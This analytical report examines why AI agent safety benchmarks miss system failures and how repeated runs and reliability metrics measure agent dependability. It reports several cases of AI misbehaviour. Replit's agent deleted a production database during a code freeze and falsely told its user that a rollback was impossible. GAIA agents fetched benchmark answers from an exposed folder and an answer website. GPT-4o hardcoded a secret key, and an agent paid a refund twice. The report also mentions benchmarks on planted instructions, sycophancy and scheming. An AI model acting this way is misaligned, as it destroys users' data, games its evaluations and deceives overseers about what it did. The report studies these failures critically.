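*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) is the better source on harm during ordinary requests. It ran every model in the same scaffold, so its results cannot be used to compare systems, but they can show whether caution towards malicious users carries over to ordinary work. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of the tasks where the user was openly malicious, but in 85.7% of those where the user meant well, the highest rate of the seven models for well-meaning users. In one harmless task, a user asked for a new function that called an outside service. The project had a separate file for secrets, but GPT-4o wrote the secret key directly into the code, where anyone with access to the code could read it.

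The unsafe rates depend on which runs are counted. Vijayvargiya and colleagues excluded every run in which the agent broke down before reaching the risky step, which happened in 35–49% of tasks. Across all kinds of user, the models were unsafe in 49–73% of the remaining runs, but in only 30–41% of all tasks. The lower figures describe what happened, but some runs were safe only because the agent failed to log in or find a file, and better agents will lose that protection. The language model that scored the runs also undercounted unsafe behavior. It flagged 35.9% of a sample of GPT-4o's runs, while two human experts judged 71.7% of them unsafe.

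*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave six leading models of February 2026 the same standard benchmark questions on social bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusal, first directly and then through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. One scaffold was a loop of reasoning and simple tools, and another added a second agent that criticised the first one's answer. Each of these two lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that the study had set in advance as negligible.

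The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate call of the model, and has a final call combine the results. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%, but the effect varied widely between models. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user by agreeing with them, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse under map-reduce and Meta's Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Nobody could have predicted either change from the average or from the models' scores without a scaffold.

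Gringras warns that much of the 7.3-point drop may be an artefact of measurement. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually lost the answer options when it split the questions up. The options were present in 75 of 150 inputs that he checked before the split, but in no more than five inputs at any one worker position. The workers then answered an open question, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers had never seen. On matched questions, switching from multiple-choice to open answers alone changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. He also used simple scaffolds without document retrieval, and Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, helped build the test software.

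The 7.3 points are therefore an unreliable measure of how unsafe map-reduce makes a model. But silently dropping part of the input is a real fault, and the scaffold would do this to other material as well as answer options. If the shop's refund agent split its work this way, the worker that issues the refund might never receive the rule that an employee must approve refunds above £100.

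## Why do so few safety benchmarks test for system failures?

Few published safety benchmarks would catch a scaffold that drops an approval rule or a payment service that replies too late. Several explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Li et al. and Yu et al. classified published benchmarks but did not ask the designers why they had left something out. Their surveys show what the benchmarks have in common, but the designers' motives can only be inferred.

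### Ranking models

Yu and colleagues trace safety benchmarks back to an older tradition in computer science, in which a test reduces performance to a single score, often on a leaderboard. To rank models fairly, designers must test them all under the same conditions. A tool that times out during one model's run but not another's makes the comparison unfair, so they have good reason to remove such faults.

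*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, a common test harness for nine agent benchmarks. The team modified scaffolds that had been failing silently, because those failures made performance look worse than it was. This was sensible for a leaderboard. Even so, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that environment errors occurred in roughly 40% of HAL's runs on two of the benchmarks. Someone ranking models will treat these errors as noise, but a shop that wants to know how its refund agent copes with them would rather keep them in the test.

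A ranking of systems would also need far more runs than a ranking of models. Suppose an evaluator wants to compare five models in four scaffolds, under six types of fault, each of them permanent, transient or intermittent. With 100 tasks and five repeats of each, the count is

5 × 4 × 6 × 3 × 100 × 5 = 180,000 runs.

Control runs without a fault would add another 10,000. Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. At that price, the 180,000 runs would cost about $331,000, but the price depends heavily on the scaffold. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of test results, includes runs of GPT-5.4 on the CocoaBench benchmark in three scaffolds. The average task cost $0.70 in the cheapest scaffold and $2.30 in the most expensive, which also had the lowest accuracy (36.6%, against 45.1% in the other two). At those prices, the 180,000 runs would cost between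 $126,000 and $414,000, and five repeats would still be too few to measure a rare failure.

The full grid is only necessary for a general leaderboard, though. A shop that has already chosen its model and scaffold needs 9,000 of these runs, which would cost about $17,000 at HAL's average price. It could save more by leaving out faults that its payment service never has. The number of configurations therefore explains why there is no general leaderboard of systems, but it is a weaker reason for never testing one system under one fault.

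Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, even though the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes in his experiment, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Designers could cite the 0.5% to defend testing one scaffold instead of four. But that figure averages over large changes in opposite directions, such as those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 on flattery. His experiment also used scaffolds only to answer benchmark questions, with no tool failures, so it doesn't measure how much the scaffold matters when tools fail.

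The focus on comparing models is well documented. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of their nine benchmarks had previously been used to test four or more of their models in the same scaffold, so even studies of agents had rarely separated the model's effect from that of the software around it. This focus probably led designers to leave out faults, though this is an inference, because a fault that affects some models more than others makes a ranking unreliable.

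### The cost of realistic tests

In 2024, ToolEmu avoided the need to build a realistic environment by having GPT-4 simulate the tools' replies. Li and colleagues report that a test took about 15 minutes this way, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox. However, human reviewers did not confirm 31.2% of the failures it flagged. Emulation is also poorly suited to testing for double payments, because a simulated payment service may not keep a consistent ledger, where the second payment would appear.

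Most later benchmarks use the sandboxes and containers described earlier, which have become much easier to set up. Kapoor and colleagues write that a single benchmark could take a person-week to set up before their harness, HAL, reduced this to hours. HAL also runs tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours.

AI agents are expensive to run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of roughly $800 in fees to test one agent on eight of HAL's benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which one pass over a software-engineering benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three leading models. Both prices are for tests in which nobody deliberately causes a fault. Hugging Face estimates that running everything in HAL eight times would cost about $320,000, compared with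 $40,000 for a single run.

Researchers have found ways to make agent benchmarks cheaper, but these could make system failures harder to find. One method, which Hugging Face credits to Ndzomga, keeps only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30–70% of the time. This cuts the cost by half to two-thirds or more and leaves the ranking of agents largely intact. The method would drop a refund task that agents complete 99% of the time because it hardly separates one agent from another, even though all the double refunds might be in the 1% of runs that fail. *EarlyEval* predicts from the early steps of a run whether the agent will succeed, and stops the run once the prediction is certain enough. If the payment service fails only at the last step, a run stopped early would miss the failure.

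These costs are documented, and they explain well why repeated runs are scarce. They explain less well why no benchmark delays a tool's confirmation. Most of the benchmarks in Li and colleagues' survey already have a sandbox, and designers could make a tool in it reply late without building a new environment. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, adapts 56 scenarios from two existing fault benchmarks and applies the same kinds of fault to any MCP server. Much of the engineering can therefore be shared between tests.

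### Scoring a long run

An evaluator can usually label a single answer within seconds, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anything goes wrong. Kapoor and colleagues collected 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or about 115,000 per run, which is far too much for people to read in full. They used language models to help inspect the logs of four benchmarks and found, for example, that agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card. Kapoor and colleagues note that agent evaluations rarely detect or penalise such actions.

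Automated judges make mistakes. Li and colleagues list several known biases: verdicts can depend on the order of the answers (about 40% inconsistency), longer answers get scores about 15% too high, and judges favour their own output by 5–7%. The choice of scorer can change a study's conclusions. Gringras calculated that replacing his language-model judge with a keyword-based refusal classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. On OpenAgentSafety, the automated judge flagged about half as many unsafe runs as two human experts did.

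Yet most agent benchmarks don't depend on such judges. By Li and colleagues' own count, only seven of the 40 benchmarks use a language model as the sole judge, though they call such judges the dominant approach. Twenty-eight use fixed rules, such as checking the state of a database at the end of the run. Fixed rules suit many fault tests because the tester knows what actually happened. For example, the tester who held back the payment confirmation knows that the money went out, so a program can count the entries in the ledger. The program still has to check for the right thing, as the double payment to Alex showed, but that takes careful design rather than a judgement about harm.

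Other system failures are harder to score. Replit's agent told its user that a rollback was impossible, and checking the database would not have shown that this was false. Whether a message leaks private information may depend on who was entitled to see it, and a series of small mistakes may do harm that nobody can attribute to one step. This difficulty is well documented and probably helps explain why long sessions get so little testing, but it doesn't explain well why tests with timeouts and duplicate payments are lacking.

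### Is reliability just another capability?

Some researchers would object that an agent which handles a timeout well is simply a more capable agent, so a test of timeouts belongs with tests of coding or mathematics. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-developed argument of this kind. The paper uses the word "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety. If a safety benchmark mostly measures capability, a company can train a larger model, get a better score and advertise the model as safer without doing any work on safety.

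Ren and colleagues tested for this as follows.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and spread.
2. They calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of the twelve scores along which the models differ most. It captured 70.8% of the variation, and each model's position along it became its capability score.
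3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree.

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A correlation below 40% counts as low. The table shows some of the results for chat models.

| Measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
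|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues argue that if a problem shrinks as models become more capable, it will probably keep shrinking without special effort, so safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. They also write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. Taken at face value, their reasoning would put most system failures outside safety research.

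Fault tests may not track capability closely, because reliability can lag behind accuracy, as Rabanser and colleagues found when they compared successive models. Ren and colleagues measured how closely benchmarks correlate with capability, but none of those benchmarks makes a tool fail, so they have no correlation for fault tests. They also insist that someone would have to measure such a correlation rather than rely on intuition, because plausible arguments about which benchmarks track capability often turned out to be wrong.

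The result may depend on the scoring rule, and Ren and colleagues' own work on calibration shows why. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had only 20.1%. The Brier score mixes two quantities. In the simple case where each answer is right or wrong, it is

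E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))],

where c is the model's stated confidence, a(c) is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct, and E is the average over all answers. The first term is the squared calibration error. The second mostly falls as accuracy rises. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. A model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.0475. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated although neither has any calibration error.

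A fault test can likewise end up measuring mostly general capability. Suppose agent A completes 90% of its tasks when every tool works and 63% when tools fail, while agent B completes 60% and 54%. If the test reports only completion under faults, A scores higher, largely because it is more capable to begin with. But A loses 30% of its successes when tools fail, compared with 10% for B. Reporting that loss separately removes much of the influence of general capability. Counting duplicate payments among the runs in which a confirmation was late does too, as long as the test also shows whether the agent completed its task.

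The safetywashing argument therefore rules out some fault tests, mainly those that record only completion, but not those that record the harm. It is also weaker for someone deciding whether to deploy a system. Ren and colleagues compare models with one another, and a correlation between two rankings does not show how often even the best model fails. A shop needs to know how often its agent pays twice, even if next year's model may do so less often. Some causes of these failures also lie outside the model, so a better model can't remove them.

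The argument's influence on benchmark designers is harder to judge. Li and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues and recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, which shows that the argument has influenced how researchers assess benchmarks. There is no comparable evidence that a designer dropped a fault test because of it, and designers were already leaving faults out before Ren and colleagues' paper.

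### What leaderboards and publication reward

Whether work is labeled as safety research often depends on which research community produced it, and Ren and colleagues remark that work by safety teams tends to get the label by default. A related explanation is that researchers gain influence by building benchmarks that many others use, and a simple score on a public leaderboard makes a benchmark easier to adopt.

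*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 studies that criticise benchmarking. It identifies misaligned incentives as a systemic flaw and argues that cultural, commercial and competitive pressures often put record scores ahead of wider social concerns. It also criticises a "one-time testing logic" that ignores how models interact with people and other technical systems. That criticism comes close to describing the gap in tests for system failures. But the review collects critics' arguments and does not measure what journals accept or what funders pay for.

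*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) revises an earlier definition of a benchmark as something that researchers adopt as a shared framework for comparing methods. In the revised definition, a benchmark is something people use to inform their decisions. The paper notes that many benchmarks were never meant to support real-world decisions, although companies often report the scores for commercial products.

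BenchRisk, a tool by McGregor and colleagues, applies reliability engineering to the benchmarks themselves. They examined 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, and 196 countermeasures. Each problem has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, and a benchmark gains points by reducing either. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like may tune their models to it, a problem with a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts such runs. McGregor and colleagues judge that this lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.3. The risk, which is severity times likelihood, therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and AILuminate gains about 0.6 points. WinoGrande, a reasoning benchmark with no such restriction, gains none.

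BenchRisk found significant risks in all 26 benchmarks it scored, each in at least one of five areas: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. The scores rest on expert judgement, and when five of the paper's contributors scored the same benchmark separately, their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement). BenchRisk shows that a benchmark can succeed as a research tool and still be a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy a system, but it does not show that leaderboards discourage fault tests.

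Single scores are also statistically weak. Gringras estimated how well one combined safety score would generalise across the conditions in his study, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1. His estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to show whether such a score is useless or very good. He advises against basing a deployment decision on a single combined score.

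Incentives can also favour fault tests. Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers may describe ordinary capability work as safety research to attract grants, and someone with a new test of tool failures could describe it that way too. Leaderboards can also change. HAL lists cost alongside accuracy, and according to Hugging Face it has paused evaluations of new models to concentrate on reliability. Rewards for simple scores probably contribute to the shortage of fault tests, but this explanation has the least direct evidence of those proposed.

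### Which causes matter most?

Cost probably explains why nobody has published anything like the 180,000-run comparison, but smaller fault studies are clearly possible. In 2026, Iannillo and colleagues, who work at universities and research institutes in Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Italy, built and ran a fault test without a co-author from a leading AI company. They took their mix of faults from problems reported in public software projects, so they did not have to weight every combination equally.

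The existing benchmarks provide a better test of the cost explanation. The memory benchmarks in Li and colleagues' survey all use attacks. Checking whether a safety rule survives when the scaffold summarises a conversation would need much the same equipment: an agent with a memory, a task and a scorer that looks for the forbidden action. Longer conversations would cost more to run, but the designers had already built most of the rest. Designers of the nine multi-agent benchmarks could also reuse their setups, by having an agent make mistakes instead of acting maliciously.

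The existing tests usually involve an adversary or a misbehaving agent, unlike the missing ones. Thirteen of the 40 benchmarks put the danger in the environment, typically as a planted instruction, four have a user who asks for harm, and six look for tendencies such as scheming or resistance to shutdown. This suggests that designers mostly start by asking who or what might misbehave, which fits a tradition of comparing models and leads them away from late replies and lost messages. This explanation is inferred from the pattern of published tests, but it accounts for the missing memory tests, which cost and scoring do not explain.

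## How can repeated runs show whether an agent is reliable?

Agent benchmarks typically run each task once and report the share of tasks that succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues object that this score does not show whether the agent would succeed at the same task again. Claude Sonnet 5 found the $200 payment to Alex in one run and paid him again in another, so an evaluator who saw only the good run would have missed the problem. The simplest remedy is to repeat each task under the same conditions, but summarising the results takes some care.

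### One success or no failures

Repeated runs can be scored by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, or by pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The pass@k measure comes from tests of code generation, where a programmer can generate ten programs, run them all and keep one that works. A shop can't choose among refunds this way after an agent has issued them. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests, introduced pass^k for agents.

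If an agent succeeds at a task with chance p, and the attempts don't influence each other, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs on the same ten tasks. The steady agent always passes the same eight tasks and always fails the other two. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of passing each task on any given run.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
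|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency (defined below) | 1 | 0.36 |

The shop could use the steady agent if an employee handled the two kinds of case that the agent fails. That would not work with the erratic agent, which may fail any of the ten tasks on any day. The steady agent's failures are also easier to find, because one run of each task reveals both. The erratic agent passes any given task five times in a row about a third of the time, and an evaluator who saw only those runs would think the task was safe.

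Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so nobody can calculate pass^k from the average score. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule:

average of p^k ≥ (average of p)^k.

GPT-4o's results on τ-bench seem to be an example. According to TinyFish's *What a benchmark score actually contains*, the model succeeded more than 60% of the time on a single run, but its rate of passing all eight runs of a task (pass^8) was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, a 60% success rate would have meant a pass^8 of only 1.7%. If the actual figure was near 25%, GPT-4o must have passed some tasks almost every time.

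Runs can also share conditions, such as a prompt template or a cache. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* treats a large gap between the two sides of the formula as a reason to look for such shared conditions. Five runs on one afternoon may all reach the same correctly configured server, so they could agree perfectly and still miss a fault like Anthropic's routing error.

Evaluators have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeeded, the usual estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. This estimate is correct on average, but it is too noisy to rely on for a single task with ten runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulations, applies the formula to an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. It gets a pass^8 of 2.2% and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good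 experience. The 2.2% only means that one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs has no failure in it. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time. The same agent would sometimes pass all ten trials and get an estimate of 100%, and such high estimates offset the low ones on average.

Per-task results are more informative than the average for judging whether a change to an agent helped. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. It also uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the number of successes on each task before and after a change. This can detect an improvement from one success in three runs to two, which pass^3 would not reflect.

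A test that gives partial credit needs a threshold for what counts as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) uses 0.75 and reports that thresholds from 0.70 to 0.80 gave nearly the same ranking of agents by pass^3 (a Kendall correlation of at least 0.89, where 1 is an identical order), but at 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74. For system failures, a threshold on the total score is risky because a run that pays a refund twice but does everything else right might well score above 0.75. The scorer should therefore fail any run that breaks a constraint.

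### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

Any drop in accuracy also lowers pass^k, so pass^k alone cannot distinguish an inconsistent agent from one that is merely weak. Rabanser and colleagues therefore designed twelve metrics meant to be independent of accuracy. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess reliability and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The team's public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives the final scores for 15 agents. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

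| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same success or failure in every run | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Action types | Similar mix of actions in every run | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Action order | Similar sequence of actions in every run | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Similar cost and time in every run | 0.68–0.81 |
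| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Higher confidence on tasks that succeed | 0.54–0.75 |
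| Predictability | Brier | Combines calibration and discrimination | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken constraint | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | Mildness of the breaches that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency for one task is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

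The February 2026 preprint used a different, incorrect formula. It divided the variance of the runs by p̂(1 − p̂), but it calculated that variance with an estimate meant for inferring a whole population from a sample. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results, so the score was −0.25 and the software set it to 0. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. Princeton University describes the fix as a switch to the variance of the observed runs, but the new formula also needs a different denominator, ¼, which is the largest variance possible for a pass-or-fail task, because with the old one every task with mixed results would still have scored 0.

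Older articles about the study still quote the wrong scores. For example, *New Paper*, the post in which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announced the preprint, gives outcome consistency as 30% to 75%. Under the old formula, outcome consistency was the share of tasks on which all five runs ended the same way.

Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without faults:

min(accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, 1).

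An agent that loses 30% of its successes when tools fail scores 0.70, no matter how many tasks it completes when they work. The metrics for changed formats and reworded instructions are calculated the same way.

For predictability, the agent rates its own confidence after each task. The Brier-based score is

1 − (1/T) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where T is the number of tasks, cᵢ is the confidence on task i, and yᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. A failure at 90% confidence contributes 0.19 to the average, while a failure at 20% confidence contributes 0.96, because the agent's low confidence could have warned someone.

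The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own score, one minus the violation rate times the average severity, and Rabanser and colleagues keep it separate so that an average cannot hide rare but severe harm. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows what would happen otherwise. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, broke a constraint in 6.4% of cases with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score is

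1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.962.

The agent averages 0.885 over the three dimensions other than safety. Including safety would raise this average to 0.904, even though the agent broke a rule in about one of every sixteen tasks.

### An experiment with 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. The team used the 165 questions in its validation set. They also used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, and left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. They used one scaffold for each benchmark.

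Rabanser and colleagues had every agent attempt each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness in how the model picks its next word. Runs still differed because of small numerical effects, which can depend on how many requests a server is processing together. They note that agents in use may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy. If so, these results could make the agents look more consistent than they are.

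The team then repeated the tasks under changed conditions.

- **Reworded instructions:** GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- **Changed formats:** software renamed data fields and rewrote dates and times, for instance turning 14:00:00 into 2:00 PM.
- **Faults:** software around the tools interfered with each call with a probability of 20%. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, rate limits 20% and network failures 15%. The rest were truncated, garbled or empty replies.

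GPT-4o also read the records of the runs and judged which constraints an agent had broken and how severe its errors were.

In the final results, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Many articles give a starker comparison from the preprint. causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, for example, reports that accuracy on GAIA rose by 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, but those rates predate the corrected formula.

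They also predate some repairs to the GAIA test. Before those repairs, the agent had access to a folder with the correct answers, and file paths revealed the name of the benchmark. In many cases the agent went directly to a website that hosts the answers. The team fixed these problems before producing the final results.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents generally chose similar actions across runs but in a different order. The order matters for a refund agent because checking the ledger is only useful before the second payment. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench, although the newest models broke fewer rules overall.

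In later tests with pass^k, current models also often fail to repeat a success. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a test of 18 models on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, came first, but solved only 52% of the tasks in all five runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 36%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best open-weight model, solved 33%. Toloka sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding that agents need more work.

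*DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) ran agents three times on multi-stage analytical tasks, which it divides into tiers labelled go, divert and stop. On 48 tasks in the go tier, GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly in all three attempts on 15 tasks and in at least one attempt on 26, so it can do 11 of the tasks but not dependably. On one tier, 11 of 13 agents got no task right in all three attempts. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on 11.1% of tasks (a pass^3 of 0.111).

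OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had equal pass^3 and pass@3 scores on the stop tier, which means that for each task, it either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. This doesn't show that its answers were right, since an agent that failed every task would also have equal scores.

### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

Reliability scores fall in a narrow range partly because of the scale. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and the 15 agents already score between 0.84 and 0.99 on it, so it can hardly rise. Even the agent with 16.7% accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.69. A gain of 0.03 on this scale may represent more progress than it appears, and it is not fair to divide 0.21 by 0.03 and conclude that accuracy improves seven times faster.

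The metrics are also less independent of accuracy than intended. On the dashboard, each agent's predictability score equals its Brier-based score. Ren and colleagues had found that Brier scores track accuracy closely across chat models, and predictability likewise has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy across the 15 agents here. This correlation should make reliability rise with accuracy, so it cannot explain reliability's lag behind accuracy and probably makes the lag look smaller.

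Outcome consistency has a different problem, because its minimum depends on accuracy. An agent with average accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)², however its failures are distributed across tasks. The minimum is 0.44 at 16.7% accuracy, 0 at 50%, and 0.36 at 80%. A model that improves from very poor to mediocre can therefore score lower on consistency simply because it no longer fails nearly everything. The dashboard fits this pattern, with outcome consistency of 0.80 for the agent with the lowest accuracy, 0.55 for one with about 50%, and 0.85 for the one with the highest.

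The claim that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy is therefore plausible, but the size of the gap depends on the chosen metrics. The narrower claim that agents often fail at tasks they can do has better support, because the pass^k results show it without any of these formulas.

Rabanser and colleagues list reasons they might be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. Reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, but it may still be improving quickly. If the trend in their preprint continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect that, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

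They also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that this would be true of a model that never fails, but point out that current models are far from that. At the same accuracy, an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random. They estimate that for unsupervised, high-stakes work, reliability would stop being an issue only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy.

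### Weaknesses of the individual metrics

A consistent agent doesn't necessarily perform well, because an agent that always fails also scores 1 for consistency. In the GAIA experiment, before the team repaired the scaffold, it lacked a component for reading spreadsheets, so the agent failed every task with an .xlsx file. Each of those tasks would have counted as perfectly consistent. An agent that pays twice after every late confirmation would also score 1.

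*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, deals with this by splitting agreement into pass^k, the share of cases the system gets right every time, and the share where it gives the same wrong answer every time. The steady agent above fails two tasks out of ten in every run. If it fails them the same way each time, its agreement of 1 splits into 0.8 and 0.2. But *CliniCARE-Bench* leaves out any case where an attempt produced no gradeable answer. A test for system failures should keep those attempts, because they may be the ones in which something broke.

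Five runs are also too few for an accurate consistency score. A task with a true success rate of 0.5 should score 0, but five tosses of a coin never split evenly, so the measured score averages 0.2. In general, if K is the number of runs, the expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

The erratic agent, with a true consistency of 0.36, would score about 0.49. Princeton University replies that the metric is meant to describe the runs that took place, not to estimate how the agent would behave in others. That is a legitimate choice, but a shop wants to know how the agent will handle future refunds. If the runs are independent, the shop can correct a measured score C by calculating (K × C − 1)/(K − 1). This would lower the best outcome consistency on the dashboard from 0.87 to 0.84 and the worst from 0.55 to 0.44.

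The robustness metrics can't exceed 1, so they don't show any improvement under the changed conditions. Some rewordings do make a task easier. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version already names France and Paris. The limit also makes the average slightly too low. If faults don't affect an agent, its ratio will still be above 1 in some tests and below 1 in others by chance, and the metric cuts off only the high values.

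Most agents scored at or near 1 on fault robustness, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures well but are vulnerable to reworded instructions. The two tests were not equally severe, however. According to the printed code, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The fault reaches the agent only if all three retries fail:

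0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021.

If the experiment ran this code, about 2% of calls looked to the agent like failures. At that rate, only about one in five runs of a ten-call task would contain a visible fault, whereas rewording affects every task.

The code also never carries out an action and then loses the reply. When it reports a timeout, the tool has not run, so retrying is always safe. The double refund therefore could not happen in this test, so a perfect score for fault robustness is not evidence that an agent would avoid it.

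The safety score depends on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to recognise and grade errors. A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, criticises the study for relying on a judge whose reliability nobody has fully tested. The severity weights are also questionable, because the instructions to GPT-4o classify exposed personal data and damaged records as high severity, with 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the formula treats scores in that range as medium and gives them a weight of only 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the judge and want to add safety metrics that humans have checked or that need no judge.

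They also claim, with hindsight, that their metrics could have exposed the weakness of Replit's agent before release, for example by testing whether the agent still followed the instruction not to delete the database when someone rephrased it. But neither benchmark includes a code freeze or a production database, and no metric would have revealed the deletion unless someone had first built a test that included them.

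The same review asks how users should weight the metrics, since a bank may care far more about broken rules than about varying costs. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can change the weights or leave metrics out, for instance when testing a brainstorming tool, which should not produce the same ideas every time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts their metrics but does not combine them into one score. It requires a minimum result for each metric, and testers must set these minimums before the runs begin. It adds measures such as how often the agent attempted a prohibited action and how often a safeguard blocked it.

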